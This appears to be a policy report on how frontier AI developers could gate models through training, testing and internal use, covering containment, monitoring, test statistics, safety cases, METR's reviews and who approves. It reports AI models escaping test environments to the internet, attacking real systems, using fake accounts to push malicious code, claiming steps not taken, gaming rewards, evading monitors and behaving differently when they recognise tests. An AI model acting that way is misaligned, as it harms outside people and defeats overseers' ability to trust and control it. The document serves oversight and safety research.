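The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and better at reasoning without writing anything down. It also sometimes claimed to have taken steps it had not, or submitted proofs it had treated as wrong in its own reasoning. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders agreed.

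Anthropic calls this a coarse go/no-go check. A NASA official with similar findings could have approved the next phase with conditions, such as limiting the model to a few teams until monitoring had covered some long sessions. The warning signs in the findings would have justified such conditions.

The worst behaviour appeared only in internal use, where Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. Monitors there found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, so a short test can easily miss them.

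Anthropic gives three reasons why the check fell short. Its automated auditor does not simulate very long working sessions well, and finding rare behaviour takes a great many such sessions. Only a small group had access, which limited the variety of work. The team also had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) adds that the company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

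Anthropic said in April that it planned to repeat the check for future models, rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot, and run more of them inside the tools that staff actually use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, describes many new controls but does not mention the 24-hour check, which leaves unclear whether later models went through it or in what form. Monitoring was still necessary, because Anthropic again caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

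The check before internal use will matter more if companies don't release their strongest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, mentions a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic plans to use only internally. For such a model, the start of internal use is the last change of stage that would trigger a review.

### Requirements for each stage before release

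The table below lists what a frontier model developer could require at three stages. Entries under a company's name come from measures it has taken, planned or asked of its partners, mostly since the incidents. The rest are inferences from what went wrong.

| Requirement | Training with tools | Tests of dangerous abilities | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | OpenAI: isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls | Anthropic: no internet by default; verify this before every evaluation | Anthropic: isolation or automatic blocking for the most autonomous agents |
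| Security of weights | Anthropic: fewer accounts with standing access; no outbound traffic by default | Inference: outside testers use the model remotely and never hold its weights | Anthropic: first test whether the model would help steal them |
| Limits on access | OpenAI: remove credentials that many runs share | Anthropic: state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt | Anthropic: the model can't manage access controls. Inference: add users in steps |
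| Monitoring | OpenAI: monitor the reasoning of the strongest models whenever they use tools | Anthropic: monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic live | Anthropic: review most agent use afterwards. Inference: monitor live where access is sensitive |
| Stop authority | OpenAI: after a severe alert, pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Anthropic: end any run that goes out of scope and alert a person | Inference: on-call staff can withdraw the model; someone outside the project approves its return |
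| Incident reporting | Inference: report to the security team and to the reviewers at the next gate | Inference: warn affected outsiders within a day | Anthropic: publish findings regularly, under clear criteria |

A developer should have the first column in place before the first training run in which a model can use tools, because OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet during training in May. Pretraining can have lighter requirements. A model that is only learning to predict text can't act on anything, so the main concern is theft of its weights. Weak models can also reasonably be exempt. For example, OpenAI's monitoring rule for training and evaluations applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

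Anthropic also asks its partners to let the model try to escape from the test environment before testing begins, without internet access and under close supervision, and to tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution, which would have removed much of the pressure behind the Hugging Face attack. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may persuade the model that it is in a simulation.

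Monitors need evidence besides the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A simple alarm for unexpected network traffic would also help, since it doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

The 30-minute rule is the most useful entry under stop authority because it makes pausing the default. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, work pauses after a severe alert unless staff can rule out a real problem. The rule still depends on the monitor classing the alert as severe and on someone answering it. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for alerts that nobody answers.

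The one-day limit for warning outsiders is stricter than Anthropic's practice in July, when the company contacted the victims three days after identifying the incidents. A full explanation can take longer. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether training caused the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower investigations could provide the basic facts sooner.

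Some problems call for a switchback (a return to an earlier stage) within training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards. It then changed the exercises that had caused the problem and resumed from an earlier snapshot. The company lost little work because it noticed the problem early.

### Whether the checks are worth the delay

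Researchers can object that a check before internal use slows their work and tests too little to be worthwhile. Mythos Preview is a fair example of the second problem, since the 24-hour check missed the worst behaviour. Discussing the same case in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) still consider testing before deployment necessary, but they want the emphasis to move to staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A short check would then catch blatant failures, and gradually widening access would provide the long, varied sessions that the check lacks.

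The check itself adds a one-day delay, which is small compared with the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its limited release. A company loses more time by widening access gradually. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, and a new model would save each of them half an hour a day. After a one-day check, 50 people get the model for the first working week, 300 for the second, and everyone after that.

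| Step | Researchers waiting | Working days | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| First week | 950 | 5 | 2,375 |
| Second week | 700 | 5 | 1,750 |
| Total | | | 4,625 |

That is a little over half a working day per researcher. If an incident would force 200 of them to stop work for three weeks, the company would lose 24,000 hours. The precautions save the company as much time as they take if they reduce the chance of such a stoppage by about 19 percentage points. If the model saved two hours a day, the reduction would have to be about 77 points. The claim that gradual access loses little time is therefore weakest for the most useful models, which are also likely to be among the most capable of doing damage. The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, so a company that considers only its own time will widen access too quickly.

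Real stoppages have been expensive. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August, and the company described significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Prevention also takes substantial resources. Months before it disclosed any incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The 24-hour check adds little expense only if a company already has containment and monitoring in place.

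On balance, the case for a short check and gradual access is strong, provided that the first users have varied work and that someone can stop the model while it is acting. If monitors review sessions only afterwards, the first users may discover a dangerous behaviour only when it harms them. A check before internal use would also not have prevented the incidents of 2026, which happened during testing. Developers have to secure the test environment before they can safely test whether the model is fit for internal use.

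## Judging the evidence and deciding who may approve

After a developer has tested a model safely, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough for the next stage. Bad results are harder to explain away if the developer wrote down beforehand which results would count as a failure.

### Criteria that a model can fail

Suppose a company requires a model to show "an acceptably low tendency to get around access restrictions" before internal use. No result can fail that requirement, because reviewers can settle what is acceptable after seeing the result. A usable version has five parts:

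| Part | Usable version |
|---|---|
| Claim | In internal coding work, the model tries to get around an access restriction in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions |
| Test | Four-hour sessions, each based on a different real request, in an isolated copy of the company's systems with the tools that staff use |
| Number | 3,000 sessions without an attempt |
| Margin | The company could tolerate 1 in 200, so the limit is five times stricter, to allow for differences between the test and real work |
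| Consequence | One attempt blocks internal use until the team has found the cause, changed the model and passed the whole test again with new requests |

The sessions total 12,000 hours, but 500 copies of the model running at once would finish them in a day. Reading the transcripts takes longer, and the graders need a definition of what counts as an attempt. For example, using a password found in a file would count, but asking a colleague for permission would not.

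The factor-of-five margin is the least certain part. It is a judgement, because nobody can calculate exactly how a test differs from real work. Writing it down lets a reviewer challenge it, and makes it obvious if the team later uses up the margin to excuse a poor result.

Some criteria need two numbers, one for the danger and one for the protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends linking them in an if-then rule. For example, a company might decide that if a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, its safeguards must block 99% of the harmful requests that expert testers devise. The company would have to explain why that much protection keeps the remaining risk tolerable, and pause if its safeguards fell short.

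### Twelve company frameworks

Few companies have published anything so definite. Stelling's team, at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The team weighted the criteria by importance and gave four areas equal weight. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it.

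Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion:

| Area | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing decisions about risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
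| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Success criteria belong mainly to analysis and evaluation. A company could therefore borrow most of the good rules about who decides from its competitors, but it would have to write much of its success criteria itself. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without specifying anything measurable.

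The scores are low partly because the benchmark describes mature industries. They also measure written commitments, so a careless company with a long document may outscore a careful one with a short document. The ranking deserves less attention than the gaps. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI also placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

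### How much a run of clean tests can prove

If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* independent sessions all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

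After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At a company whose staff run 50,000 sessions a day, that would mean 500 failures a day.

| Clean sessions | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The same arithmetic applies to finding a rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs on average, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 3,000 runs, the chance is 26%.

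That is also a problem for good models. A model that tries to get around a restriction once in 10,000 sessions is ten times better than the criterion above requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing. The company could instead run about 4,750 sessions and allow one attempt, which would support the same claim and reduce the good model's chance of failing to about 8%. The company has to choose a design before testing, because deciding to allow one attempt after seeing one would weaken the test.

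Repeated testing creates the opposite error. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test by luck. If a team tests ten snapshots with this rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Reviewers therefore need a record of every attempt, including those the team abandoned.

All of these figures assume that the sessions are independent. Suppose the team builds 300 sessions by running ten tasks 30 times each. If the task alone determines whether the model misbehaves, the team has really run ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%. When repeats are only partly alike, a standard approximation gives the equivalent number of independent sessions:

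effective sessions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of repeats per task and *r* is the correlation between them. With 30 repeats and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 sessions are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, which gives a limit of 7%. Agents that share information are even less independent. Once one of OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet, others could read about it on the message board, so the agents' earlier clean record was a poor predictor of their later behavior.

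The sessions must also resemble real use. Thousands of 20-minute sessions cannot show how rare a behaviour is if it appears only after four hours. The calculation also includes only the failures that somebody notices, and every method of monitoring a model misses some.

### Models that recognise a test

A spacecraft valve tested in a vacuum chamber will respond to cold and pressure as it would in orbit, if engineers have reproduced the conditions that matter. But a language model may recognise a test from clues in the text it is given, such as an implausible company name or a password left in an obvious place, and behave differently from how it would in real use.

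By the usual figure, Claude Mythos Preview seems to have suspected it was being tested in 29% of test transcripts. A model may not write down its suspicion, so Anthropic looked for signs of it in the model's internal activity. It also tried suppressing those signs to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

Suppose a model recognises 29% of 300 clean sessions as tests and behaves well in those only because it has recognised them. The other 213 sessions put the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour at 1.4% instead of 1%. This small correction is valid only if the recognised sessions are a random sample of the 300. But the model may be most likely to recognise the sessions that offer a dramatic chance to do harm, which matter most to the reviewer. If so, the 300 clean sessions provide almost no evidence about serious harm.

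Newer models have made the problem more pressing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) describes the AISI hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, that is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%.

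In one run, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they realised they were being evaluated. If awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement, it could disappear in real use.

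Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems after concluding that it was still in a simulation. A reviewer therefore can't correct for this belief by adding a fixed amount to the measured failure rate. It is better to run the same sessions three ways: unchanged, with the internal signs of suspicion suppressed, and with an explicit statement that this is a test. If the failure rate differs much between them, the team doesn't yet know how the model behaves in real use and should not claim to have met the criterion. Suppression may alter other behaviour too, so reviewers also need evidence from real use, starting with a few closely monitored users.

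### Safety cases

Passing a test doesn't show that the test represents real use well, so someone has to argue that it does. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers using a checklist only confirm that the team ran each required test, but a safety case also requires the team to explain why those tests are enough, and reviewers can reject the explanation.

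Checklists are quicker to audit and make it harder for a team to explain away a missing test, but they can miss risks that nobody thought to list. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to a process for discovering new categories of risk, and Mythos Preview's most consequential ability was outside the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. A sensible scheme would include a short checklist of compulsory tests within the safety case.

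Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that such cases usually rely on. An inability argument is that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the skill. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The balance between these arguments should change as the model moves from gate to gate:

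| Gate | Claim | Main argument | Evidence that the team adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training with tools | The model can't cause serious harm from inside the test environment | Inability and control | Results from the previous model; an attempt to escape under supervision |
| Internal use | The model won't seriously damage company systems | Control and alignment | The 3,000 sessions; results with suspicion suppressed; proof that staff can stop the model |
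| Limited release | Chosen partners can use it safely | Control | Attacks on the safeguards by experts; incidents from internal use |
| General release | The public can use it safely | Control | Misuse seen among partners; safeguards tested at full scale |
| Later update | The earlier case still holds | Comparison with the reviewed version | New tests for each claim that the change affects |

The team should keep the same document throughout, replacing forecasts with results. It should also name the findings that would defeat each claim, so that after a new incident the team can quickly find the part of the case it undermines. A case can cover later models if it states its limits. For example, in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR reviewed in October 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low and that the assessment also applied to future models within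 a specified scope.

Anthropic's August report divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the latter with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Other claims cover the measures that would limit harm if the model were misaligned.

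Separate claims are reassuring only if they can't all fail for the same reason. If two protections each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together 1% of the time. If a model that recognises tests can fool both, they may fail together as often as 10% of the time. The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so someone outside the team should be assigned to look for flaws in it. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors but is hardly an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

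### METR's review of Anthropic's case

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

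They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR relied mostly on the inability argument, which weakens with each more capable model and will be the first to fail. Anthropic would then need stronger evidence for control and alignment, where METR found the report lacking.

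The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing its comments.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument about automated research follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk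 Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic would have passed each time if reviewers at a gate had asked only whether the conclusion was probably right. Reviewers should record separately whether the model seems safe enough and whether the developer's case establishes that. If the model seems safe but the case is weak, they could let it proceed with conditions and require better evidence before the next gate. Otherwise the developer will use the same weak methods on a more dangerous model.

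Reviewers should also keep their first assessment on record. When Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, so outsiders could see what the original had lacked.

### Who may approve

The project's staff know the model best and can decide within hours. They notice things that are never written down, and they can fix the problems they find. But they want their project to continue, and their colleagues are waiting for it. Pressure like this can sway a decision, as it did the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, who had advised against launching. Project staff are a reasonable choice to approve routine updates, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

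A separate company officer with no responsibility for release dates can see confidential evidence and still refuse approval. Stelling and colleagues found this arrangement rare among the twelve companies they assessed. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, only Anthropic documented a similar position, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Even a separate risk officer may depend on the chief executive for their pay, budget and job. The officer is in a stronger position if they report to the board and only the board can dismiss them.

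Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, could also help. According to Mowshowitz, the trust may request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when he wrote.

An outside reviewer has less to gain from a release and can compare several companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from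 an audit.

Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority and relies on Anthropic's permission. The objection about METR's independence is also serious, but its published criticism shows that it is willing to embarrass the company. METR is therefore a valuable source of evidence, though it can't yet decide whether a company may proceed.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify cleanly. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge whether the reviewers were competent.

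METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

A government body can bind every company in its territory, so a cautious developer need not lose ground to a careless one. It can also punish concealment. But governments often lack specialists, can be slow, and may favour or punish companies for political reasons.

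The legal power may also be hard to use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the complaint that a bill Anthropic drafted for Congress would set an extremely high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the draft better.

California's SB 53 leaves approval with the companies but lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. That is a small sum for a frontier developer. The fines also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

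No single approver is best for every decision. The Pentagon sends the most serious risks to the most senior officials, and an AI scheme could move a decision further from the project as the possible harm grows:

| Decision | Who approves | Who reviews the evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Update with no change on the company's list | Project leader | Automated tests, with spot checks by the safety team |
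| First training with tools; first internal use | Safety officer outside the project | Company specialists who don't work on the model |
| First release, or a major new power to act | Safety officer, with appeal only to the board | Outside reviewer with access to the internal evidence |
| Any stage at which a failure could kill many people | Government body | Outside reviewer and government specialists |

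The last row would require new law in the United States, where the federal review is voluntary. Until then, the outside reviewer should at least be able to publish an objection before the model proceeds, so that the public learns of the risk before the company takes it.

### Rules for waivers

Any scheme will sometimes block a model for a poor reason, such as a faulty test, so it needs a way to grant exceptions. The danger is that exceptions become routine, as NASA's did before the Challenger accident. These rules would make that harder:

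- The person who wants the model to proceed can't grant the waiver. It has to come from someone at least one level above the normal approver.
- The waiver names the missed criterion, the result, the snapshot and the permitted uses.
- It includes extra protection, such as fewer users or live monitoring.
- It expires on a fixed date, and nobody can renew it without new evidence.
- A second waiver of the same criterion triggers a review of both the criterion and the model.
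- The outside reviewer receives every waiver, and the company publishes the number granted.
- Nobody inside the company can waive a criterion that guards against mass deaths.

A company can avoid needing a waiver by changing the rule instead. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI also released the model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The company may have had good reasons for the changes, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation. Changing a criterion should therefore require the same approval as a waiver, and the change should not apply to a model already under review.

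Suppose the model in the earlier example makes one attempt to get around a restriction in its 3,000 sessions, and so fails the test. The 95% upper limit is now about 0.16%, which is about a third of the 0.5% that the company could tolerate, up from a fifth. If the model merely opened a folder it had been told to avoid, the board could reasonably let 50 people use it for two weeks under live monitoring while the team looked for the cause. If it tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, the board should refuse to let anyone use it, even though the statistics would be the same.
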